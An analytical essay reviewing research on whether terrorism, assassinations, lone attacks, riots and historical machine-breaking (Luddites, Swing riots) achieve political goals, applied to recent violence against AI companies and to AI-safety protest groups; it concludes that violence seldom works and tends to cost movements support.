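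The 10% of groups that won number about 27, and in most cases terrorism had little or nothing to do with their victory. Several Armenian groups, for example, disbanded when the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, events they had done nothing to bring about. Jones and Libicki name some exceptions: the African National Congress in South Africa, the National Liberation Front in Algeria, and the Irgun, a Jewish underground group in British-ruled Palestine. Even in Algeria and Palestine, they think terrorism was important but not sufficient. All three groups belonged to much larger political movements.

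Jones and Libicki doubt that a group's choice of targets explains whether it wins, and put more weight on how much it demands. No group that wanted to remake society or rule several countries has won since 1968. Abrahms's data also fit this explanation, since three of the eight demands for territory succeeded and no demand to transform or destroy a state did. Both explanations could be right, because groups with sweeping aims may also be more willing to kill civilians. Rival governments might resist a worldwide ban on superintelligence as stubbornly as they resist a revolution. A ban would formally be only a change of policy, but it would require them to give up a technology they consider vital.

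Neither of these counts compares groups that used terrorism with similar groups that didn't. Virginia Page Fortna's 2015 article "Do Terrorists Win?" makes that comparison, using 104 rebel groups that fought civil wars between 1989 and 2004. Nearly all rebels kill some civilians, so she classed a group as terrorist only if it systematically and indiscriminately attacked public civilian targets to influence a wider audience. None of the terrorist groups won outright. They were also less likely than other rebels to achieve their larger political aims, and their wars lasted longer. They may have done less badly against democracies. Weak groups may turn to terrorism because they are already losing, which would make terrorism look less effective than it is. Fortna adjusted for the strength of the rebels, but her adjustment can't capture everything that makes a rebellion weak.

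### Evidence that attacks win concessions

The best-known argument that terrorism works comes from Robert Pape, an American political scientist. He examined suicide campaigns from 1980 to 2003 and reported that the target country made significant policy changes after six of eleven. He concluded that suicide terrorism had spread because terrorists had learned that it works. By 2005 his count was seven of thirteen, according to E-International Relations.

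Abrahms objected that ten of the eleven campaigns were against just three countries: Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey. He also thought Pape had counted small gains as victories. Pape scored Israel's limited withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, although by Abrahms's figures the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167% in the same period. The withdrawals were still concessions, though they fell far short of a state. It is less clear that the bombings caused them, because Israel and the Palestinians were already negotiating.

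Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, studied African civil wars month by month and found that governments were more likely to let rebels into negotiations, and offered them more concessions, when the rebels carried out more terror attacks. A study that records only one outcome per war would miss this pattern. The finding is compatible with Fortna's, because a rebel group can be invited to several rounds of talks and still lose the war. It concerns armed groups with leaders whom a government could invite to talks.

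In "Does Terrorism Work?" (2010), the economists Eric Gould and Esteban Klor compared how Israeli public opinion changed between 1988 and 2006 in places that suffered more or fewer attacks. They found that local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, especially among groups that traditionally leaned right. Past a certain number of attacks, Israelis became less willing again.

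Gould and Klor found that opinion changed more in the places that were attacked, which is strong evidence that terrorism can move the public towards what the attackers want. A peace plan or an economic slump would affect the whole country, so it could not easily explain the difference. But the comparison misses any effect that reached everyone at once, such as anger in Tel Aviv at a bombing in Jerusalem. Gould and Klor did not test whether nonviolent pressure would have worked better.

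They also found that attacks led Israelis to vote more for right-wing parties, while those parties themselves moved left, so someone who looked only at election results would have concluded that terrorism had hardened Israel. This complicates a common argument, made in an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, that terrorism makes a bargain less likely by strengthening hardliners. *The Political Consequences of Terrorism* (2012) found that in 18 parliamentary democracies between the late 1960s and 2003, right-leaning governments did hold on to power better than left-leaning ones when faced with international terrorism, but this does not show whether they conceded less.

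Much of the disagreement arises because researchers define success differently. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) wanted a united Ireland and did not get one, so it failed by the standard Abrahms used. Jones and Libicki count it among the groups that ended through politics, after the Belfast Agreement of 1998. A researcher who counts any significant change of policy could call the same agreement a success, since it gave Irish nationalists a share in governing Northern Ireland.

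Attracting attention is an even easier standard to meet. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, an academic overview, concludes that terrorism largely fails to change policy but often succeeds as communication. Abrahms agrees that it can publicise a cause, and cites the Palestinian attacks around 1970, which brought an obscure grievance to the world's attention. Opponents of AI have less to gain from publicity, because most Americans have already heard their complaint and want more regulation.

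### When an assassin hits or misses

An assassin may hope to change the direction of a country or company simply by removing its leader, without any bargaining. Whether this works is hard to test, because countries whose leaders attract assassins are often unstable already and might have changed anyway.

In their 2009 article "Hit or Miss?", the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken estimated the effects of assassination by comparing countries where the leader died in an attack with countries where he narrowly survived. Once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, small accidents often decide whether the target lives. In November 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. The two groups of countries should therefore be similar, and later differences between them can be attributed to the leader's death.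 Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker actually used the weapon, and 59 leaders died.

*Do Assassinations Change History?* (NBER, 2008), which summarises an earlier version of Jones and Olken's paper, reports that an autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after its leader was assassinated than after a failed attempt. Assassinations in democracies produced no such change in institutions. Jones and Olken also found that a leader's death tended to make small conflicts worse.

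The 13-point difference is between attempts that killed the leader and attempts that failed, so it doesn't measure the effect of making an attempt. Fewer than a quarter of the 251 attempts killed the leader. If failed attempts changed nothing, the average attempt would raise the chance of a move towards democracy by only about three points. If a failed attempt lowered that chance by more than three points, for example because the survivor cracked down, the average attempt would make such a move less likely. Jones and Olken found some weaker evidence of such a backlash.

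A company's chief executive is more like an elected leader than a dictator. A dictator may hold a regime together personally, so his death can start a fight over who rules and how. A prime minister who dies is replaced through an established procedure, and the successor faces much the same voters and parliament. A board can appoint a new chief executive as quickly, and that person inherits the same investors, customers and competitors. A founder who controls most of a company's votes is a little closer to an autocrat, but does not control rival companies.

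Jones and Olken's outcomes also differ from what someone who wants to stop AI cares about, which is whether a successor keeps a particular policy. They measured elections, institutions and wars. Their results can't be turned into an estimate for companies, but the finding for democracies gives no reason to hope that killing one person would redirect an industry.

### People who attack alone

Researchers know much more about who lone attackers are than about what they achieve. "Bombing Alone" (2014), by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, is one of the larger studies and covered 119 people in the United States and Europe who had planned or carried out terrorism alone or with one partner. Most were religious or right-wing extremists, and fewer than a fifth cared mainly about a single issue such as abortion. Many in the sample mixed a political cause with a personal grievance.

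Most of these lone attackers were not completely isolated. In 79% of cases other people knew about the attacker's extreme views, and in 64% friends or family knew that he intended violence. About a third had a history of mental illness. Emily Corner and Gill later compared lone attackers with members of terrorist groups and found that the odds of mental illness were more than 13 times as high among the lone attackers. This may be because groups turn away recruits who seem unreliable.

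Nobody appears to have systematically compared lone attackers' aims with later policy, as Abrahms did for groups, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The murder of Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's prime minister, in November 1995 is the strongest case for the view that a lone attacker can succeed. Yigal Amir, a law student, shot him to stop him handing territory to the Palestinians. Six months later Benjamin Netanyahu, who had opposed Rabin's agreements with the Palestinians, won the election by less than one percentage point, and Israel and the Palestinians have never reached a final peace agreement.

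Even in Rabin's case, the cause is uncertain. His successor, Shimon Peres, had a large lead in the polls after the murder and lost it after a series of suicide bombings early in 1996. The result also depended on an evenly divided electorate and a rival who was ready to reverse the policy. The AI industry has no equivalent, since the leading companies' main rivals are building the same technology. Other murders have been followed by the opposite of what the killer presumably wanted. Within a week of Martin Luther King's death in April 1968, the United States enacted a law against racial discrimination in housing that had been stuck in Congress.

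### Propaganda of the deed

The longest test of scattered political violence began in the late 1870s, after some European anarchists had come to believe in "propaganda of the deed", the idea that a dramatic act would rouse the masses more effectively than pamphlets. Over the following decades, individuals and small groups killed a French president, a Spanish prime minister, an Austrian empress, an Italian king and an American president. The historian Richard Bach Jensen estimates that anarchist attacks killed about 150 people outside Russia before 1914. The man accused of attacking Altman's home allegedly had a similar hope of rousing people through a dramatic act.

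Governments responded to attacks with laws that also restricted people who had attacked nobody. In 1878 two men tried to kill the German emperor within a month of each other. The socialist party had sent neither man, but the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, used the attempts to ban socialist meetings, associations and newspapers for 12 years. In December 1893 a bomb in the French parliament killed no one, but France restricted its press within days. After the president's murder the following summer, it outlawed anarchist propaganda altogether. Two years after an anarchist shot President McKinley in 1901, the United States barred foreign anarchists from entering the country.

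The finding that killing an autocrat makes democracy more likely is an average, and Russia was an exception. People's Will, an organised revolutionary group influenced by similar ideas, killed Tsar Alexander II in March 1881. That morning he had approved a plan to let elected representatives advise on new laws. His son dropped the plan and tightened police control.

Some anarchists wanted repression because they thought it would drive workers to revolt. The attacks did not start the revolution they were meant to, and workers mostly joined trade unions and parties instead. Germany's socialists, who could still stand for election, nearly tripled their vote between 1877 and 1890 despite the ban. By 1891 Peter Kropotkin, the best-known anarchist thinker of the time, was warning that a few kilos of explosives could not destroy institutions built over centuries. RAND notes that the anarchist movement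 later turned to nonviolent methods such as general strikes, as the working classes became more active and governments more tolerant of their protests.

### Why a lone attacker cannot bargain

In their 2006 article "The Strategies of Terrorism", the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter explain how a weak group can sometimes win concessions. Such a group can't defeat a government, so it has to change what the government believes. Claiming to be strong and determined is useless, since a bluffer would claim the same. Attacks are more convincing because they take money and organisation and put members at risk of prison or death, so a group that keeps attacking shows that it can probably continue. Political scientists call this costly signalling. The government may then decide that giving way is better than facing years of further attacks.

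But a concession is worth making only if it buys something. Suppose attacks cost a government or an industry *H* a year, and giving in to the demand would cost it *C* a year. If the people making the demand control a share *q* of the attacks and keep their word, giving in saves *q* × *H*. It makes sense only if

*q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose that attacks cost an industry $200 million a year, and that meeting the attackers' demand would cost it $100 million. A group behind 80% of the attacks could offer to end $160 million of those losses, and the industry would gain by accepting. If the attackers are strangers to one another, and none controls more than one attack in a hundred, the most that any of them can offer is $2 million. An attacker in prison controls no future attacks. More destructive attacks would raise the industry's losses (*H*), but the share of attacks that the imprisoned attacker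 controls (*q*) would still be zero.

When the IRA called a ceasefire, its members mostly obeyed, which showed the British government that the people it was talking to could carry out what they agreed to. Nobody could call a ceasefire among people who have never met and who attack AI companies for different reasons. The Unabomber did promise to stop if newspapers published his essay, but he was still free and had already carried out a long series of bombings, and he won only publication.

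A concession could end violence without anyone making a promise on the attackers' behalf, if it removed their reason to attack. This could happen in a dispute over one data centre. It is less likely for AI in general, because a ban on superintelligence could satisfy people who feared superintelligence but not people with other grievances. People with other causes could also learn from a visible surrender that attacks work. Giving in would then lead to more violence, making *q* in the formula negative.

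Scattered attacks are also poor signals. A man who throws a firebomb may prove that he is willing to go to prison, but he gives little evidence that anyone else is. If more attacks followed, a company would have reason to expect further harm, but it would have nobody to negotiate with and could only hire guards and ask the police for help. Scattered attacks should therefore be even worse at forcing concessions than organised terrorism, which has a poor record. This is an inference from how bargaining works, and no one has tested it directly on lone attackers.

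Such attacks can also spoil other people's negotiations. Kydd and Walter describe extremists who attack during peace talks to make the other side doubt that the moderates can control the violence. A lone attacker may unintentionally raise the same doubt about AI safety advocates, who have no control over him.

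## How violence changes support for a protest

Yudkowsky's main argument against attacking AI developers is that it would not stop AI, but he also claims that violence makes people less sympathetic to a movement. Researchers have tested similar claims on riots, vandalism and road blockades. Most studies find that peaceful protest wins support and violent protest loses it, but a few find that riots moved voters towards what the rioters wanted. Nobody seems to have tested how an attempt to kill a company's chief executive affects support for a cause.

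### How researchers measure the effect

A researcher can't measure how riots change opinion just by comparing places that had riots with places that didn't. Riots break out where people are already angry, and voters there might have changed their minds without a riot.

A natural experiment gets round this by using a chance event in place of random assignment. Researchers often use rain because it keeps people at home. If two counties are alike except that it rained in one of them on the day of a protest, a later difference in their votes probably comes from the protest. The researcher divides the difference in votes by the effect of rain on protest. In an invented example, rain lowers the chance of a riot by 20 percentage points, and rainy counties later vote one point more Democratic. A riot then lowers the Democratic vote share by 1 ÷ 0.2, or five points.

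The method requires that rain affect votes only through protest. In 2024 the political scientist Jonathan Mellon listed 194 possible violations of that requirement. Even a small violation matters, because the division magnifies it. If rain also moved votes by 0.4 points for a reason unrelated to protest, the estimate in the example would be wrong by two points.

In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to read about different protests and then asks what they think. The researcher can change only the tactic and keep the cause the same, which real events rarely allow. But participants answer within minutes of reading a short text that they might never have noticed outside the study, so their answers may not predict how they would vote a year later.

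### Riots, rain and votes

The best-known evidence that violence backfires comes from Omar Wasow, a political scientist who studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. His 2020 article used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate how violent protests affected voting. Naked Capitalism's *Why the UK (and US) Left Is Wrong To Be So Dismissive*, a defence of nonviolent struggle, quotes his main estimates. Violent protests probably caused a 1.5–7.9% shift among white voters towards the Republicans in that year's presidential election, enough to give Richard Nixon his narrow victory. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%.

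Wasow attributes the difference to news coverage. Newspapers and politicians talked about civil rights when police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers, and about law and order when protesters started the violence. In The New Yorker's *How Violent Protests Change Politics* (2020), he said that peaceful protest had achieved much of what the militants wanted "without splintering the Democratic coalition".

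Wasow used rain only to estimate the effect of violent protest. For nonviolent protest, he compared similar counties with and without protests, but the protests may have happened where voters were already moving towards the Democrats. The evidence on violence is stronger, but the estimate is imprecise, since the top of its range is about five times the bottom. It may also miss part of the effect, because television showed the riots to voters everywhere and a comparison between counties can't detect a change that happened in all of them.

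The main counterexample is the Los Angeles riot of 1992, which began after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. It killed 63 people and did more than $1 billion of damage. About five weeks later, Californians voted on public spending. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared local votes on school funding before and after the riot, using votes on university funding as a benchmark. Support for school spending rose, which they attributed mostly to Black and white voters whom the riot had brought into politics. *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, a review by Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues of the psychological research, notes that the effect was larger among people who lived closer to the violence.

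Enos and his colleagues could not use an outside factor, such as rain, that influenced where riots happened. The acquittal and the riot came on the same day, so their comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two. Voters appalled by the verdict might have supported the schools even if nobody had rioted. The two studies also measured different things. A voter in a liberal city could approve money for schools after a riot while a white voter elsewhere turned to a candidate who promised order.

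One of the strongest studies of peaceful protest concerns the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Andreas Madestam and three colleagues found that rain on that day lowered the Republican share of the vote at the next congressional election by about 1.6 points. Each additional protester was associated with about 13 additional Republican votes. The researchers repeated the analysis with rain on 627 other dates, when there were no rallies. Rain on hardly any of those dates had as large an effect, which is good evidence that the rallies affected the vote.

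The same check can expose a weak result. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios used rain to estimate that the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 had increased the Democratic vote. But rain in six of the nine other periods they tested also predicted the vote, including rain in a two-week period about a month before the protests began. They suggested this was because wet springs tend to lead to wet summers. That may be right, but something unrelated to the protests could also explain the link between rain and the vote.

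### Reading about violence

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018), in *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, tested how violence against a group that most people despise affects support for the protesters who use it. They had 800 people of varied politics read about a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, readers thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and therefore supported them less. Support for the white nationalists rose.

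Violence by the white nationalists did not reduce support for them in the whole sample, perhaps because most people's opinion of them was already so low. But Republicans, who disliked them somewhat less, supported them less when they were violent. This suggests that a movement with public goodwill can lose more support through violence than one without it. AI safety advocates could lose a good deal of support, since most Americans share their wish for more regulation. An attack might also increase sympathy for the AI companies, as it did for the white nationalists.

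In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six more experiments, on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property than when they protested mildly. Participants' political ideology made little difference to this effect. In five of the six experiments, people also supported the cause itself less.

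A movement can lose public support even if its cause does not. A voter can decide that Stop AI's members are fanatics and still want Congress to ban superintelligence. Stop AI would find it harder to recruit and raise money if its own support fell, but a fall in support for the ban would affect every group that wants one.

A meta-analysis by Nassim Orazani and three colleagues (2021) pooled 14 experiments and two other studies. On average, readers supported the protesters' cause less after learning of violent protest than after learning of nonviolent protest. The effect was modest, averaging 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones. With a difference of 0.39, a randomly chosen person who read about a nonviolent protest would be more supportive than one who read about a violent protest about 61% of the time. With a difference of 0.22, the figure would be about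 56%, and if violence made no difference, it would be 50%.

### When a radical flank helps

Those experiments asked about the group that committed the violence. PauseAI has more reason to worry about how people see a peaceful group when others who share its cause turn violent. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022, in two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Support for a moderate group was higher when a radical group in the same movement used tactics such as destroying property, even though the moderate group had done nothing different. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

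This result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because the radicals can become less popular while the moderates gain support. But the participants read about two clearly separate groups, whereas after the attack on Altman's home, some critics blamed everyone who warns about extinction. People who can't tell the moderates from the attacker will not see a contrast between them.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that support for a peaceful group falls by *L* points among people who link it to the attacker and rises by *G* points among everyone else. If a share *w* of the public makes the link, the average change in support is

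(1 − *w*) × *G* − *w* × *L*.

As an invented example, if a group loses ten points of support among people who blame it for an attack and gains one point among everyone else, the attack harms the group once more than one person in eleven blames it. When the loss is that much larger than the gain, the group needs nearly everyone to see the difference between it and the attacker. PauseAI's public condemnation of the attack could help people see that difference, as could expelling people who talk about violence.

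Shuman and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting research by asking whom a protest is meant to influence and what those people are meant to do. Lawful, peaceful protest seems best at persuading sympathisers to join. Opponents are unlikely to join, but they may accept a policy change to end disruption. During the civil rights movement, for example, sit-ins helped to change policy in counties where about 58% of voters had backed segregation. The sit-ins were least effective where support for segregation was extremely high.

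The review adds that opponents need to believe that conceding will end the trouble. A sit-in can create that belief if the protesters seem reasonable and promise to leave once they are served. A radical flank can also create it if opponents think they could make a deal with a moderate group. Purely violent protest usually gives opponents no such reason to believe that conceding will work, and a lone attacker has no deal to offer.

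A 2022 article by Eric Shuman and four co-authors gives the best evidence that limited violence can help. It examined the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, which were overwhelmingly peaceful. Conservatives who lived near both peaceful and violent protests became more supportive of the movement's policy goals than those who lived near only peaceful protests or none. This happened only in relatively liberal counties. The violence was also not randomly distributed, so it may have broken out where opinion was already changing for other reasons.

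About two-thirds of the public already want more regulation of AI, which puts them closer to the sympathisers than to the opponents. Advocates mostly need those people to turn up, write to politicians and vote, and violence seems to do the most harm to this kind of participation. Researchers used software to identify violence in protest photographs on Twitter and found that it predicted lower attendance at later protests in Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela. Some experiments did find that a radical flank made people more willing to join the moderates, but Chenoweth and Schock, who studied whole campaigns, found that armed flanks reduced participation.

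AI companies and hostile politicians are more like the resistant audience. Disruption might move some of them, and a peaceful blockade or strike can cause disruption without hurting anyone.

### Disruption over climate and AI

Researchers have recently studied climate protests, in which activists have blocked roads and thrown soup at paintings. In a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in Germany, disruptive tactics reduced awareness of climate change and support for the protests, as did violent policing.

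A study of real protests reached a more favourable conclusion. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), by Climate Emergency Fund, a charity that funds disruptive activists, reports that more people said they were worried about the climate after protests, and that the increase was larger than the 0.5–0.8% that followed a heat wave or major dry spell. The researchers found no group that disruptive protest made less concerned. The charity has an obvious interest in this result, but the result is plausible. A survey experiment makes every participant think about the climate, whatever they read, while a real blockade can put the subject in the news for people who had not been thinking about it. This may outweigh their annoyance with the protesters.

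Publicity would help opponents of AI less, because most Americans already share their complaint. No published experiment seems to have tested how people react to peaceful or violent protests against AI, although one would be cheap to run. It would need to measure views of the protest group, the proposed law and the company separately, since an attack could affect each differently.

### How confident to be

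Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, reviewed this research in *Do Protests Work?* (2025), considering only natural experiments that measured real-world outcomes. He left out survey experiments because their results might not carry over to real life, and studies that merely compared places with and without protests because they can't establish causes. He disclosed that he had given money to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work.

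Five studies passed, and only Wasow's was about violence. In the table, positive numbers mean a result in the protesters' favour, and the 95% ranges are calculated from the standard errors Dickens lists. The studies scale their results differently, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Protest | Outcome | Change, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.6 | 0.2 to 2.9 |
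| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates | +2.5 | 1.2 to 3.7 |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Share saying the US spends too little on the environment | +0.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 | 0.3 to 5.1 |
| Violent Black-led protests, 1968 | Democratic vote share among white voters | −5.6 | −10.4 to −0.7 |

Dickens set aside the Black Lives Matter study because rain at other times also predicted the vote. The other three peaceful protests had an average effect of 1.6 points. If peaceful and violent protests had the same effect, a gap as large as the one between that average and Wasow's result would appear less than 0.5% of the time.

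He concluded with 90% confidence that peaceful protest probably works. As a reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he also put an 80% chance on violent protest not working, including a 40% chance that it backfires. That leaves a 40% chance that it does little either way and a 20% chance that it helps. Yudkowsky is considerably more confident in claiming that violent factions lose public sympathy and then fail.

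Another reader was surprised that Dickens was so confident with so little data. Dickens replied that one flawless study with a barely significant result should move an undecided person to about 80% confidence. But no study that relies on rainfall as a natural experiment is flawless, and his strict inclusion rule left him with only one study of violence. His figure for violent protest is reasonable only if the survey experiments he excluded from the review also count as evidence, and he does give them some weight.

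Another objection was that journals might not publish findings that violence helps a protest. "Nobody wants to write the 'violent protests work' paper," one reader argued, and no reviewer would want to approve it. Suppose that ten studies found that violence helps and ten found that it harms, and that journals published eight of the studies that found harm but only four of those that found benefit. Anyone who counted published papers would think the evidence ran two to one against violence when it was evenly split.

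Some studies favourable to violence get published. The article on Los Angeles appeared in the *American Political Science Review*, a leading political science journal, and Shuman and his co-authors published theirs in *PNAS*. A surprising result can also help a researcher's career. In the meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, published studies showed a larger advantage for nonviolence than unpublished ones, as publication bias would produce, but the gap disappeared once they adjusted for differences between the protests. Dickens ran two statistical tests on the same studies and found no sign of such bias, although tests on only 16 studies could easily miss it.

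Publication bias is also a problem for the evidence on peaceful protest. When Dickens assumed that there was one unpublished study with no effect for each of his three positive results, the average effect fell by half, to 0.8 points, and was only just statistically significant. Critics of an earlier report, *Protest Movements* (Özden and Glover, 2022), objected to judging evidence by the number of significant results, which is misleading when studies that find nothing go unpublished. Özden and Glover conceded that some publication bias was likely.

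The reader who raised publication bias also argued that successful violent groups scare people into not calling them violent, so experiments that label a group "violent" cover only groups that failed. That could be true of a militia that controls a town, but a lone attacker under arrest can't scare newspapers out of calling the attack violent.

Dickens accepted that there is very little evidence on small protests, and most AI protests are small. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US commented that she would not have changed course much if his review had found no effect. She sees protests as a way to show commitment and build a movement, and doubts that a handful of historical cases can measure this. She has a point that five studies can't cover much, but that also means they can't show that her protests are working.

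### From a crowd to an attempted killing

The attack on Altman's home differed from anything in these studies. Wasow and Enos studied riots by large crowds, and the survey experiments mostly described scuffles, vandalism or blocked roads.

The most plausible explanation of how the Los Angeles riot could have helped is that voters saw a large community in distress or wanted to prevent another riot. That explanation does not apply to a single attacker, who, unlike a riot of thousands of people, gives politicians little reason to think that a grievance is widespread or that trouble may return.

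The target of the violence also matters. McCoy (2019), in a paper for the University of California's free speech centre, argues that American riots in the twentieth century tended to get results when they were spontaneous and damaged only property, but not when they were planned or when anyone was hurt or killed. McCoy allows for exceptions, and the Los Angeles riot would have to be a large one. An attempt to kill an executive is both planned and aimed at a person, so McCoy's argument implies that it should be less likely than a riot to get results. Survey experiments are consistent with this, since people turned against protesters for much milder acts.

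The damage to the movement could also be smaller than in the experiments. In most of them, the protest group itself committed the violence, so readers had good reason to blame the group. People who know that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had no role in PauseAI may blame only him. Most Americans have probably never heard of PauseAI, so the attack can't lower their opinion of it.

A survey already under way when an attack took place would tell pollsters more, because they could compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after. Without one, the best available figures are Pew's, which are much cruder. Pew found almost no change in concern about AI between June 2025 and June 2026, the later date being about two months after the attacks. If the attacks made people less worried about AI, the effect was too small or too brief to show, or something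 else cancelled it out. Pew did not ask whether the attacks had made anyone less willing to join a march or listen to an advocate.

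## Violence against machines, scientists and companies since 1811

Attacks over AI are too recent to show much about what such violence achieves, but people have been attacking other technologies and trades for more than two centuries. Some won higher wages for a while, or drove a machine or business out of a district. None of the campaigns described here ended a technology or trade nationwide.

### The Luddites

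In 1811 knitters in Nottinghamshire and surrounding counties began breaking the frames they used to make stockings. The next year, croppers in Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, and weavers in Lancashire also attacked machines. Smaller outbreaks continued until 1816. Workers in each district organised their own attacks, without a national leader. The knitters did not object to machines as such, since their families had used similar frames for generations. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, Luddites demanded minimum wages and an end to the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship. They could not legally bargain for either, because Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799.

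Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this kind of attack "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters worked in scattered cottages, mostly at frames rented from their employers, so strikes were hard to organise and harder to sustain. Breaking the frames made sure that work stopped. Other workers had been getting results this way for most of the previous century. Riots by weavers in the west of England in 1726–27 ended in something like a collective contract, and riots in the Northumberland coalfield in the 1740s won the miners a sizeable pay rise. Hobsbawm thought the method was at least as effective as any other such workers had before national trade unions, though he added that this was "not to claim much".

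The knitters also won agreements for higher pay from most employers in the stocking trade by February 1812, according to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class*. Thompson wrote that this was one reason the first wave of frame-breaking stopped. The arrival of troops was another. By Hobsbawm's figures, the government used 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made frame-breaking punishable by death.

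The croppers fared much worse, because they wanted employers to give up a technology and not just to pay more. In April 1812 a few of them shot dead William Horsfall, a mill owner who used the new shearing machines and had loudly denounced the Luddites. Of the events of those years, his murder most resembles an attack on an AI executive. The following January the authorities at York hanged three men for the murder and 14 more for other Luddite crimes. The number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire still rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 by 1817, according to figures that Thompson quotes, and by then about a third of the county's croppers had no work.

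Machine-breakers in some other places did delay new technology. Hobsbawm credits the cloth workers of Wiltshire, who rioted in 1802, with postponing mechanisation there until after the Napoleonic Wars. But he could not say how much of the delay they caused, because many small employers also disliked the machines, fearing larger competitors who could afford them. Machine-breakers also had their neighbours' sympathy. Hobsbawm says nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although plenty of small employers must have known who had broken their frames.

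### Captain Swing

In 1830, farm labourers had more success against threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Their riots began in Kent that August and were named after "Captain Swing", the made-up name signed on threatening letters to farmers and landowners. The labourers wanted higher wages and the removal of the machines. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Crowds went from farm to farm, and the unrest spread along the roads without central organisation.

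In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate the machines, then compared the results with records of more than 3,000 incidents. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a machine and 13.6% in parishes without one. That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble.

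Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to test whether threshing machines caused the riots of 1830. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to how angry their labourers were. They also had fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer than other parishes in earlier decades. This is good evidence that the machines were an important cause of the riots.

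The size of the effect is less certain. This method implies that each extra machine caused more than six riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably too high because most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements for one. If the sources recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, each machine caused about 0.7 riots. The link between machines and riots was weaker near manufacturing towns, where a labourer who lost his winter work could look for another job.

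In the second half of 1830 rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 executions and shipped nearly 500 people to Australia. Many labourers got a pay rise, but Hobsbawm says they soon lost it. The threshing machines, however, "did not return on anything like the old scale", and he judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking of all.

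It apparently took little further violence to keep the machines away. Hobsbawm and his co-author George Rudé counted only six more machines destroyed in four south-eastern counties between Christmas 1830 and the end of 1831, a count that *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something after Swing?* examines. Voth and Caprettini also reported, in an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines*, that areas with riots adopted new technology and patented more slowly for decades. They left this claim out of the published article, so it is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

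The labourers succeeded partly because some farmers were willing to lose their machines. An official in one Wiltshire district reported that farmers were leaving their machines in the open for the crowds to destroy. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, which led the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, to send magistrates a letter reminding them that the law protected machines like any other property. Labour was cheap in the southern counties, and farmers paid local taxes to support the unemployed, so a threshing machine did not save them much. AI companies, by contrast, expect to make a great deal of money from the technology their opponents want them to give up.

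### The riots and the vote

The Swing riots may also have helped to change how Britain was governed, although few of the labourers had asked for that. At most 3% of the English population could vote at the time. The election in the spring of 1831 was effectively a referendum on a bill to widen the vote and give seats to the new industrial cities. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared each constituency's result with those of earlier elections.

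The reformers' average share of a constituency's seats rose from 43% in 1830 to 57% in 1831, and it rose more where there had been more riots nearby. In Aidt and Franck's simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of the rise. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large. One method used the travel time from the Kent village where the riots began, since the unrest spread outwards from there. The largest estimates imply that the reformers would have lost ground without the riots, which is a reason to prefer the smaller ones.

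Aidt and Franck think that the riots, which came only a few months after the French had overthrown their king, frightened voters into accepting a limited reform before something worse happened. But in a later study, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), they found that violence had less effect on politicians than on voters. They examined the House of Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301, and report that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Violent unrest in towns had some influence on members of Parliament, and violent unrest in the countryside had none.

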